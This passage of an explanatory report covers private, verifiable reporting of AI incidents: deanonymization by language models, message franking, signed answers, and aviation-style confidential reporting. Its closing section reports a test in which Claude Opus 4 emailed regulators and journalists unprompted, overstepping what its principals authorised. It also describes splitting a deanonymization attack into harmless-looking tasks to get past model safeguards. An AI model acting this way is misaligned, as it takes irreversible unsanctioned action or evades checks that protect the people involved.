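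An earlier Privacy Pass design for limiting use was weaker. According to slides presented at the IETF, it protected users only if the attester, issuer and origin did not collude, and it had to reveal some information to the attester to enforce the limit. ARC is unfinished, and the working group adopted it in October 2025 on the condition that a panel of cryptographers approves it before the group's final review, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*.

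### One pseudonym for each context

The developer often needs to ask the clerk something a week later, such as whether the folder contained junctions. The relay can carry an immediate reply to her report, but it can't find her again. A pseudonym solves this. Her app calculates

P = F(s, context)

where s is a secret on her device and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know s. In the context "hospital account" she always has the same pseudonym, and in the context "phone app" she has a different one. The developer can leave an encrypted question under the first pseudonym, and her app can check for it through the relay. The developer can also ignore a pseudonym that has sent nonsense. The app must prove that s belongs to a valid credential, or an attacker could invent a new pseudonym for every report. A plain hash of her name and the context would not do, since anyone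 with the staff directory could reproduce it.

In return, the developer loses much of its ability to tell whether the same person is behind several deletions. Suppose one person caused 200 of the 300 deletions, 120 through a hospital account, 50 in the phone app and 30 in the public chat app. The developer would see three people, so it could still tell that the deletions are concentrated, but not that one person caused all 200. If the person had 200 accounts with a credential for each, the developer would see 200 people. Pseudonyms would therefore also have hidden the operation that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, which is the strongest argument for letting a developer compare accounts. Tying each credential to a passport would fix this, but whoever checked the passports would have a list of everyone who could have sent a report.

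The choice of context also affects the clerk, because her reports within one context can be linked, and the links can expose her even if the text doesn't. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 2,000 staff contact the relay in a typical week. If the hospital learns that a report about its wards arrived that week, it has 40 suspects. If it learns that the same pseudonym sent another report in a different week, it can look for people who contacted the relay in both weeks, which on average leaves the clerk and one other person. A third report would almost certainly leave only her. The weekly dummy messages would prevent this, because everyone would then contact the relay every week.

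### Recognising people by what they write

Relays, tokens and pseudonyms don't change the words of a report, and since early 2026 several studies have shown that language models can often identify a writer from those words alone. One test case was 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic conducted with an AI interviewer and published as transcripts in December 2025 after redacting some details.

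In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. Another model searched the web for publications that matched each project and rated its own confidence. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six, some of them single-author theses. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. To get around the models' safeguards, Li split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the interviewer had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

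In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile. These users were easier to identify than most because the researchers had chosen people who linked to their own LinkedIn pages and so were not trying to hide. From the Anthropic interviews, the agent named 9 of 33 scientists, though nobody could fully confirm the matches.

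In another experiment, the same researchers split the comment histories of Reddit users into two parts, at least a year apart, and had models match the parts among 10,000 candidates. The models matched about a third of the users at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches they made were right. So even if two pseudonyms are mathematically unlinkable, what their owner writes about may still link them. The risk grows with the amount of text, so a clerk who writes two short reports is much safer than one who writes fifty. In a test on film discussions, at 90% precision, the models matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

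Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that they could verify, or 3.4%. This figure is only a rough guide because nobody knows the participants' identities for certain. To measure success more reliably, they had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then had 15 model set-ups try to identify the person behind each. The best five identified 47% to 48% of them. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching, identified 15% to 28% without any web search. All these people had public web pages, so the results are weak evidence of how easily someone without one, such as a clerk, could be identified.

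The attacker can also use a model's stated confidence to judge which answers to trust. In Wen and Li's tests, 89% to 97% of the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as highly confident were right. When a model had found the right name in its search results but chose somebody else, it usually named a specific innocent person. Such errors can do harm, since a hospital that ran this kind of search on an anonymous complaint might discipline the wrong employee.

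### A rare condition and a date

Suppose the clerk writes that the agent deleted the scans of a patient who was diagnosed with a certain rare disease on 3 March. If the disease affects one person in 100,000 each year and the hospital serves 500,000 people, it diagnoses about five patients a year. The chance that another was diagnosed on the same date is about 1%. Anyone who can search the hospital's records, or who knows the family, can therefore identify the patient. In a country of 60 million, even a reader who doesn't know which hospital it was would have fewer than three people to choose from, on average.

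Sending a report through a relay, a mix network or the post doesn't protect the patient it describes, because these methods hide only the sender. The patient's record can also expose the clerk who sent the report, because many hospitals log which staff open a file, and few people will have opened this one.

A report can reveal its sender without containing any names, in which case removing names does not help. Software that removes names and other identifiers from medical notes also misses some of them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions tailored to one institution found patient information missed by both the removal software and the reference annotations used to grade it.

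### What the defences cost

The most reliable defence is to replace free text with a form. If the clerk can choose only the agent's version, the type of operation and a likely cause, she can't mention the disease, but she also can't mention junctions unless the form lists them. A form can still identify people. Four questions with ten options each allow 10,000 combinations, so if 300 reports were spread over them at random, about 97% would be unique. The questions should therefore be about the software, which many customers share, not the ward or the shift.

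Blurring the date or delaying the report is of limited help. If the report gave only the month, the patient would usually still be the only one with that disease. The report would have to give only the year to cover all five patients. Holding it back for four weeks would stop anyone from identifying the clerk by comparing times, but at 300 deletions a week, about 1,200 more would happen before an engineer read it. That delay would be unacceptable for the catastrophic conversation.

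The remaining option is to rewrite the text before it leaves the hospital. Masking names alone achieves little. When Wen and Li masked them in 143 interviews that at least one model had identified, at least one model still identified 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the models' average success from 75% to 34%, although some models noticed the resulting contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would also send an engineer looking for the wrong fault. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut their success to 22%, but an attacker can leave that instruction out.

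*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system that rewrites text to make its writer harder to identify. A model with web search first lists the details that could identify the writer. Another model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details, and the changes show which passages are risky. AURA restores the original wording everywhere else, generates several replacements for the risky passages, and keeps the version that reveals least. The researchers tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that their attack had already traced to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the writers again.

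| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word or word fragment | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word or word fragment | 4–10 | 59% |

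Differential privacy performs badly here because it adds noise to each word, and enough noise to stop the attacks makes the text useless. AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but it has no formal guarantee, and a stronger model next year might identify people whom these three could not. Its first step would also send the clerk's most identifying details from the hospital to a search company, because it looks them up on the web. A version that always protects the same eight attributes, such as age, job and place, avoids that search. With open-weight models that a hospital could run on its own computers, it left 3 to 12 of the 53 interviews identifiable.

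"Useful information" in the table means facts that a researcher would want from an interview about work. An engineer might lose less useful information when a report is rewritten. The engineer would learn as much about a faulty clean-up from "a patient's scans, some time last year" as from the disease and the date. But if the agent had recommended a dangerous dose for that disease, the disease would be the most important fact in the report, and a rewrite that protected the patient would have to remove it.

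## Proving that a reported conversation took place

If the clerk reports anonymously, the engineer who receives the report has no account to check it against, and if the hospital has zero data retention, the developer has no log of the conversation either. The clerk could have invented the agent's answer, or the developer could deny that its model wrote a real one.

A screenshot does not prove that a conversation took place. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that anyone can forge one, that users can silently edit exported text, and that a sharing link often shows whatever the platform currently stores. Courts already face this problem in cases such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiffs submitted conversations as evidence that a chatbot had contributed to serious harm. Xing and colleagues note that the authenticity of such records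 depends on seized devices, admissions or the assumption that nobody altered the platform's logs.

### Authenticity and deniability

Authenticity means that the recipient can check where a text came from and that nobody has changed it. Deniability towards third parties means that this check convinces only the intended recipient, because anyone else has to allow for a forgery. The clerk may want both, so that the safety team believes her but a copy of the report that reaches the hospital doesn't prove that she gave the agent access to the folder. An ordinary digital signature by the developer would give her authenticity without deniability, since anyone can check it.

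Deniability protects people less in practice than in theory. In *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, Leiken and Park discuss studies of American and Swiss cases in which judges accepted messages from deniable chat apps as evidence. They think the judges were right, because people can also forge letters and lie under oath, and courts weigh such evidence by asking who produced it and whether anything else supports it. In two other studies they cite, people mostly believed a chat transcript until researchers explained deniability to them. The clerk's manager would probably believe a leaked copy too, but the clerk could still dispute it, which would be much harder if it carried a valid signature.

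### Message franking

Encrypted chat services have a similar problem. They cannot read messages, so they cannot tell whether a reported threat was actually sent. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking in 2016. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now encrypts Messenger chats by default and, according to its *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), can see a message only if a user reports it.

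Franking uses a commitment, a short value that fixes a text without revealing it. Let H be a hash function that also takes a secret key. To send a message m, the sender's phone picks a random key k and calculates the commitment c = H(k, m). The rest takes four steps:

1. The phone encrypts m and k together for the recipient and sends the result with c.
2. The service, which can't read m, calculates a tag t = H(S, c, sender, recipient, time) with a secret key S that only it has. It forwards everything with the tag.
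3. The recipient's phone decrypts m and k and checks that H(k, m) equals c. If not, it rejects the message. Otherwise a sender could attach a commitment to "hello" to a threat, and the recipient could never report the threat.
4. To report the message, the recipient sends m, k, c, t and the delivery details to the service, which recalculates c and t. If both match, the sender did send that message.

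To verify reports, the service stores only its secret key, S, and no messages. *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, 2017) began the formal study of such schemes. A sound scheme must prevent recipients from reporting messages that nobody sent, and senders from sending messages that nobody can report. The tag is also deniable, because only the service can check it and the service could have made it itself.

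### The salamander and the kitten

Facebook's scheme failed for pictures. To save time, the sender's phone encrypted each attachment with AES-GCM, a fast standard method, and franked only a short message containing the attachment's key, its identifier and a hash of the encrypted file. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) showed that this let a sender deliver an abusive picture that Facebook's moderators would never see.

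AES-GCM doesn't commit to its content, so an attacker can build one encrypted file that opens correctly under two different keys. Dodis and colleagues made a file that showed a salamander, standing in for the abusive picture, under one key and a kitten under the other. Image viewers ignore certain parts of a file, so the attacker can hide the other picture's bytes there. Finding suitable starting values took about three hours on an ordinary processor.

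The attacker uploads the file once and sends the recipient two messages about it, first with the kitten's key and then with the salamander's. The recipient sees both pictures and reports the conversation. Both messages passed all of the cryptographic checks in Facebook's software, but because they had the same file identifier, the software treated the second as a duplicate and put only the kitten in the report.

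Facebook paid the researchers a reward and changed its server so that it no longer discarded attachments based on the identifier. It kept AES-GCM on users' phones because replacing it would have meant updating every app while still supporting old versions. Dodis and colleagues criticised this repair because a later software change could bring the vulnerability back, and they designed a fast encryption method that, unlike AES-GCM, commits to its content. An AI service that let users report uploaded scans or files would also need encryption that commits to its content.

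### Tagging an AI's answers

Franking could be adapted to an AI service as follows. This is a hypothetical construction and not a description of an existing product. For each exchange, the developer calculates

t = H(S, prompt, answer, model version, date)

and sends t with the answer. It then deletes the conversation and keeps only S. The clerk's app stores the text and the tag, and if something goes wrong, she sends both through a relay. The developer recalculates t and accepts the report if it matches. No separate commitment is necessary, because the developer's software has to read the text anyway. For the million conversations in the worked case, a 32-byte key would replace about 20 gigabytes of stored text.

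Developers already do something similar with a model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, each block of Claude's reasoning has a signature field, which the company checks when a customer's software sends the block back. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says the same field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The signature doesn't cover the answer, which is the part the clerk would report.

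*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Anthropic both rejected altered blocks of encrypted reasoning but accepted unaltered ones in a different account, so the blocks were not tied to a user or a session. If incident tags worked the same way, a reporter could submit someone else's genuine answer as her own. Including the account in the tag would prevent this but would also tell the developer who was reporting.

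The more serious weakness is that the developer has a conflict of interest. A chat service judges disputes between its users, so *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) treats the service as trustworthy when it checks reports. An AI developer would be judging complaints about its own product. Although the tag stops users from inventing answers, the developer could deny a real answer by declaring its valid tag false or by attaching random characters in place of a tag, and the clerk couldn't tell because she doesn't have S.

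### Evidence that others can check

A public signature prevents the developer from denying an answer. Phala, which offers AI models in protected hardware, signs a hash of each request together with a hash of the response. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a similar receipt that also identifies the model. Xing and colleagues have both the user and the server sign a summary of the whole conversation, which adds only 0.9% to the size of a 21-kilobyte text. But then the user can't deny the conversation either.

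Asymmetric message franking lets a recipient prove to a moderator who sent a message without proving it to everyone else. Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues designed it in *Asymmetric Message Franking* (2019) for chat apps that hide the sender from the service. Ordinary franking doesn't work in these apps because the service has to put the sender's name in the tag. The sender signs with her own secret key and the public keys of the recipient and a moderator. The recipient can check on arrival that the moderator would accept the signature, and the moderator can check who signed. The signature proves nothing to outsiders, because anybody can make a forgery that looks the same to them. In the researchers' implementation, a signature was less than 500 bytes and the operations took less than 10 milliseconds.

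In an AI service, the developer could take the sender's role, the clerk the recipient's and a regulator the moderator's. The clerk's app could reject any answer with an invalid signature, and the developer couldn't deny a genuine signature to the regulator. A copy leaked to the hospital would not prove that the service gave the answer. Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian have since cut the moderator's computation sixfold and the data it exchanges sevenfold (*Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging*, 2026). Like the tag, this use of the method for AI answers is hypothetical, and it would need the developer's agreement.

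### Proofs from an ordinary web session

The clerk might also obtain evidence without the developer's help. TLS, the protocol behind "https", protects her connection to the chatbot, but it doesn't give her anything to show others. Her browser and the server share the keys that authenticate the traffic, so she could write a false answer and authenticate it herself. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by adding a verifier to the connection:

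1. When the connection opens, the browser and the verifier each get a share of the keys, so the browser can't authenticate a false message alone.
2. They compute the encrypted request together, without the verifier seeing its content. The server replies as it would to any browser.
3. The browser commits to the reply before it receives the verifier's share, after which it can't change the text.
4. The browser reveals the parts the clerk chooses and proves that they match the commitment.

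Over a long-distance connection, opening the session took 2.85 seconds and the joint request took 2.52 seconds. The proofs in the three example applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, works in a similar way. A separate notary can take the verifier's place and sign the result, which the clerk can later show to anyone who trusts the notary. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that, in a version planned for 2025, the user uploads about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 for every kilobyte sent and 0.04 for every kilobyte received. At that rate, a one-kilobyte question with a 100-kilobyte reply would take 39 megabytes, and a request that resends a 20-kilobyte conversation would take about 225. TLSNotary's *Introduction* also describes a less demanding mode in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic, but this is secure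 only if the traffic really passes through the verifier. TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, and its developers at PSE have paused work on version 1.3.

The verifier must take part before anything has gone wrong, and the clerk can't know in advance which conversation will end in a deletion. Users of the public chat app can reopen an old chat and notarise the page, because the developer stores those chats. With zero data retention there is nothing to reopen, so the hospital would have to notarise every conversation.

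| Evidence | Who can check it | Can the developer deny a real answer? | Would a leaked copy prove anything to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag made with the developer's secret key | The developer | Yes | No |
| Public signature | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric franking | The chosen moderator | Not to the moderator | No |
| Notarised web session | Anyone who trusts the notary | Not to them | Yes, if the hospital trusts the notary |

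### What a genuine proof leaves open

Every method in the table can authenticate a misleading report. Namavari and Ristenpart give an example in which Bob seems to mock Alice's loss because she has left out the earlier message he was answering. They propose that the service count how many messages each person has sent and received, and include the current counts in its tags. Moderators can then see the order of the reported messages and how many are missing between them.

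An AI developer could number the turns of a conversation in the same way. A report containing turns 4 and 7 would show that turns 5 and 6 were missing. But if the report ended at turn 7, the developer wouldn't learn that the agent restored the files in turn 8. A user can also regenerate an answer 200 times and report only the worst version, which would still have a valid tag.

Hiding private passages creates a similar opportunity for deception. With DECO, the clerk can prove one part of a reply while concealing the patient's name, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a dishonest user can quote a phrase out of context. DECO can prove that the phrase came from the right field of the web page's data, but it doesn't show whether the hidden sentence before it was "Never run this command".

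The report may also misrepresent the prompt. Someone could ask the model to write a command that deletes a test folder, then report the answer as an unauthorised deletion. A thousand false reports would need a thousand real conversations, but that would be a small obstacle. If the tag covers the prompt, the developer can read the request and reject the report, unless the customer's software put part of the instructions somewhere the tag doesn't cover. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), which proposes signed answers for existing AI services, states that such a signature doesn't prove that the output is true, that a particular model produced it or that there was no hidden prompt.

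Agents raise a further difficulty, because the harm happens on the customer's computer. In the case of the 48,218 files, a tag could have proved that the model issued a particular clean-up command, but not that the command ran or that the folder contained junctions. The customer's software sends the result of each command to the model in the next request, and the customer can make that software send anything, so a tag on that request proves only that the software sent the claimed result.

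### How the proof can expose the reporter

Evidence that ties a report to one conversation can also tie it to one person. The service handles a million conversations a week, or about 1.7 per second, so a tag that gives the time to the second leaves one or two possible conversations. Even with zero data retention, the developer may have a record of which account was active at that second. A tag that gives only the day leaves about 143,000 possible conversations. As with tokens, a separate key for the hospital's tags would also identify its reports as coming from the hospital.

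How the user obtains the proof can also expose them. Phala's *verify signature* tells customers to fetch a receipt with the same credential they used for the request. If the clerk fetched a receipt only after a deletion, this would expose them, just as requesting a new token would. The developer should therefore send a tag with every answer.

Even a tag with no time or account in it doesn't hide the clerk from a determined developer. The developer's software wrote the answers, so it could secretly store a 32-byte hash of each one beside the account number, which would take up little more than 32 megabytes a week. The developer could then trace any report that quoted an answer word for word to its author's account. The clerk can't check whether such a list exists.

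Rewriting the text would stop it from matching the list, but it would also invalidate the tag. The developer could hash each sentence with its own random value and tag the hashes together. The clerk could then delete the sentence about the patient's disease and still prove the rest, but she couldn't replace it with a vaguer one. The remaining sentences would still match the list if the developer had also hashed them individually for the list.

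A zero-knowledge proof would hide the clerk better, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who proves that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. The clerk could similarly prove that a genuine answer contained a command to delete files, without showing the answer. This would hide her among everybody who received such a command that week, but the engineer would learn nothing about the junctions.

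## Confidential reports through an intermediary

If somebody knew who the clerk was, an engineer could ask her about the junctions. A confidential report makes this possible through an intermediary, an organisation that learns her name, asks her questions, removes whatever identifies her and passes the rest to the developer. Unlike an anonymous report, a confidential one protects her only while the people who know her identity keep their promise not to reveal it. US aviation has relied on such a promise for 50 years.

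### Fifty years of aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

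The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, it concluded that people would report more freely if another agency opened the reports. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

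1. A pilot, a mechanic or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without identifying anyone.
3. Analysts choose some reports for closer study, and may phone the reporter to clarify a point.
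4. NASA returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter as a receipt and removes identifying details from the rest.
5. It destroys the original and puts the edited account into a public database.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It usually receives over 10,000 a month, but in February 2026 it received only 8,846. Analysts produced 36 alerts from that month's reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but after one about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

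The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is not a neutral source, but a pilot it had punished over a leaked report would have had good reason to complain publicly.

If the victims of 60 of the 300 deletions wrote to such an intermediary, an analyst could learn about the junctions within days by phoning a few of them. While the intermediary still had the names, the analyst could also see that five of the reports came from one person with five accounts. Once the intermediary returned the strips, it could no longer link that person to a report sent the following month, so it could answer the developer's third question only for a short time.

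### What immunity covers

Pilots value the receipt because of what the FAA promises in return. The agency will not use their ASRS reports to punish them. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event was not a crime or an accident and did not show that she was unqualified.
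- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

NASA leaves the names in when it passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

These exceptions would leave reporters like the clerk unprotected in the cases that matter most. If the deleted scans delayed a patient's treatment and the patient died, an AI scheme with the same rules would treat the event as an accident, and the clerk would lose her confidentiality and immunity. If a nurse reported that a colleague was using the agent to work on a biological weapon, the police would receive the nurse's name along with the report. An AI scheme could do better by forwarding the suspect's name and withholding the reporter's.

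Immunity is also harder to arrange for AI incident reports than for aviation reports. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them. The hospital could discipline the clerk, the developer could close the account, and a data protection authority could fine the hospital. No single body can waive all three penalties, so an intermediary would need a separate promise from each. The clerk would care most about the hospital's promise, which the developer cannot make.

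Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, combine the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents. They argue that Europe should treat people who report AI incidents as it treats people who report aviation incidents. EU Regulation 376/2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with mandatory de-identification and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, they find that worries about exposing trade secrets led to under-reporting. The aviation rules show that a legal duty to report can coexist with leniency, but not how many more reports leniency would bring from a hospital, where the reporter may have no licence to protect.

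### Where an AI incident can go now

*FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, audited 12 reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database. Eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

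The clerk would struggle to find the right form. Apart from OpenAI's form for harmful content, the developers' forms in the audit are for reporting security vulnerabilities. An agent that deletes files without an attacker involved may not qualify. The incident databases accept almost anything, but they exist to inform the public. CERT comes closest to NASA's role because it accepts reports about any company's system, allows anonymity and coordinates with those affected, but it also focuses on vulnerabilities.

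FLARE-AI is a reporting form that tries to remove this confusion. It first asks whether harm has already happened, whether somebody could use the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending it can be a crime. Otherwise the form asks for 6 to 30 pieces of information, depending on the case and how many questions the reporter is willing to answer. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and security agencies at once.

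By default, FLARE-AI's server stores nothing, so a court could not obtain the clerk's name from it. But nobody there can phone her or edit what she wrote. If she sends her account to five recipients, each holds it under a different policy. FLARE-AI therefore solves the problem of where to send a report, but it remains unclear who will protect the sender. The researchers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers test early versions with flaws they had found themselves. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, and a hospital clerk may find it harder to use than those testers did.

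### Categories or a story

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. Rare combinations of answers can identify people, and they can disappear from the published data when the publisher suppresses small groups or adds noise.

With 300 deletions, the answer categories must be very broad. Suppose the publisher requires at least 10 reports for each combination of answers. A form with three questions and four answers each has 64 combinations, which would average fewer than five reports, and nearly all of them would fall below the minimum. With three answers to each question there are 27 combinations, and about two thirds would reach the minimum if each report were equally likely to fall into any of them. An engineer would then learn which of three kinds of operation went wrong, but not that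 the folder contained junctions.

Yet the same researchers want investigators to have the text of the model's reasoning, everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and a record of whose permissions it had, in addition to the transcript and the agent's actions. They reconcile this with coarse categories by separating the evidence a company preserves from the part it discloses. They suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce the fault, and for courts, but leave open which details belong at which level.

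NASA, by contrast, publishes the reporters' own narratives in its *ASRS Database Online* after analysts remove identifying details. This works because someone who knows aviation reads each report and can ask the reporter about it. An intermediary for AI incidents could publish categories and give the developer's engineers an edited narrative, but it would need analysts who understand both software and hospitals. At one hour per report, 60 reports a week would occupy about two people full time.

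### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents fall on the company, not the intermediary. The main one in Europe is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this duty has begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the start date of Article 73. Under the Act's *Article 113*, provisions that were not postponed have applied since 2 August 2026.

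Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that Article 73 already binds the makers of AI for certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The bank's reading seems more sensible, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. But the bank lists the Commission's guidance on Article 73 as still a draft, so a cautious company would report now.

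A second European duty is clearer. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

| Duty | Does it apply in December 2026? | Who receives the report | Time limit |
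|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Disputed | A national authority, or the AI Office if one company makes both model and system | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
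| New York's RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

These laws protect the company's secrets better than the user's. Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains no clause on confidentiality or personal data, but Article 78 obliges the authorities to keep information confidential, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. General data protection law also applies. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, from 2027, requires an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. Before passing a report to other agencies, state officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the list does not include the privacy of the people in the transcript.

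SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk. The clerk could not use this channel because she works for the hospital, but California must let members of the public report critical incidents to the state.

The European and Californian laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, so few of the 300 deletions would trigger a report. The catastrophic conversation probably would not either until somebody got hurt. When Article 73 applies, the provider must investigate and may not first alter the system in ways that could affect a later search for the cause. With zero data retention, the provider would need to get the transcript from the hospital.

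### How the promise fails

An edited report can still identify the person who sent it if it matches only a few conversations. NASA (2021) removes the names of companies as well as people, and a reader can still learn from a report of a confusing taxiway. An AI report has to name the product, or nobody can fix it. Three hundred deletions a week are about 43 a day. If a third of them involved a clean-up and a tenth of the customers were hospitals, a report of "a clean-up in a hospital on Tuesday" would match one or two conversations, which a developer with stored logs could find. The analyst can't see those logs, so can't tell which harmless-looking detail gives the clerk away. Language models can also infer things about the clerk from her writing style. Waiting for several reports of the same fault and sending the developer one merged account would be safer, but the first victims would wait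 longest for a repair.

A court can demand the names while the intermediary still has them. NASA limits this risk by returning the strip and destroying the original, but it receives 10,000 reports a month, so even if it processed each one within a week, it would hold about 2,300 identifiable reports at a time. The FAA's promise does not restrict a judge in a private lawsuit. If a patient sued the hospital over the lost scans, the lawyers could ask an intermediary for AI reports who had reported the loss, and a preservation order like Judge Wang's could forbid the intermediary to destroy anything. The AI Office can also order companies it directly supervises to retain data.

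A law could make the reports privileged. The US did this for medicine in 2005, when the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protected reports that healthcare providers send to approved safety organisations from most subpoenas. Without such a law, the intermediary can delete names quickly, or encrypt them so that it cannot read them itself.

The intermediary may also depend for income on the company it is supposed to watch. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes, are paid by the companies whose flaws they handle. This can work for security flaws, because the company wants to buy them before criminals do. It works less well for a report that would embarrass the developer, because the developer could cut the budget, narrow the scope or respond slowly to alerts.

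ASRS has this problem to some extent, because the FAA funds it. Some people feared that a 2025 review of the programme would lead to cuts, although Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, reported an assurance that the review was routine. But the FAA does not employ the analysts, and an advisory committee drawn from across aviation oversees their work. For AI, all large developers could pay a fixed levy, so that none could punish the intermediary by leaving. The intermediary could also publish how many alerts it sent to each developer and how many received an answer.

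People with the most to lose tend to stay silent. The FAA's waiver excludes people who broke a rule deliberately, committed a crime or had a recent violation, so they gain little by reporting. A hospital negotiating with its insurer, or a developer about to launch a product, has similar reasons to keep quiet. Someone who asks an AI system for help with a weapon will not report the conversation.

Underreporting also distorts the figures. If 10% of victims report one year and 20% the next, reports rise from 30 a week to 60 even though the agent is no worse. NASA does not verify the reports it receives, so even 2.3 million of them can't show how often a mistake happens.

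### When the AI system files the report

An agent's software can record every command the agent runs, so it could report a deletion that no person has noticed. But the published rules for models mostly call for restraint. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that some Claude models working inside the company can escalate concerns directly. It also asked Claude to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it did not yet trust Claude's judgement and mistakes could do great harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, bars models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

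In a test Anthropic described in May 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 invented evidence of fraud in a drug trial, access to email and instructions to act boldly. The model wrote directly to US regulators and journalists. An employee who did this would know the company and its people, but a model may have seen only the documents someone chose to show it.

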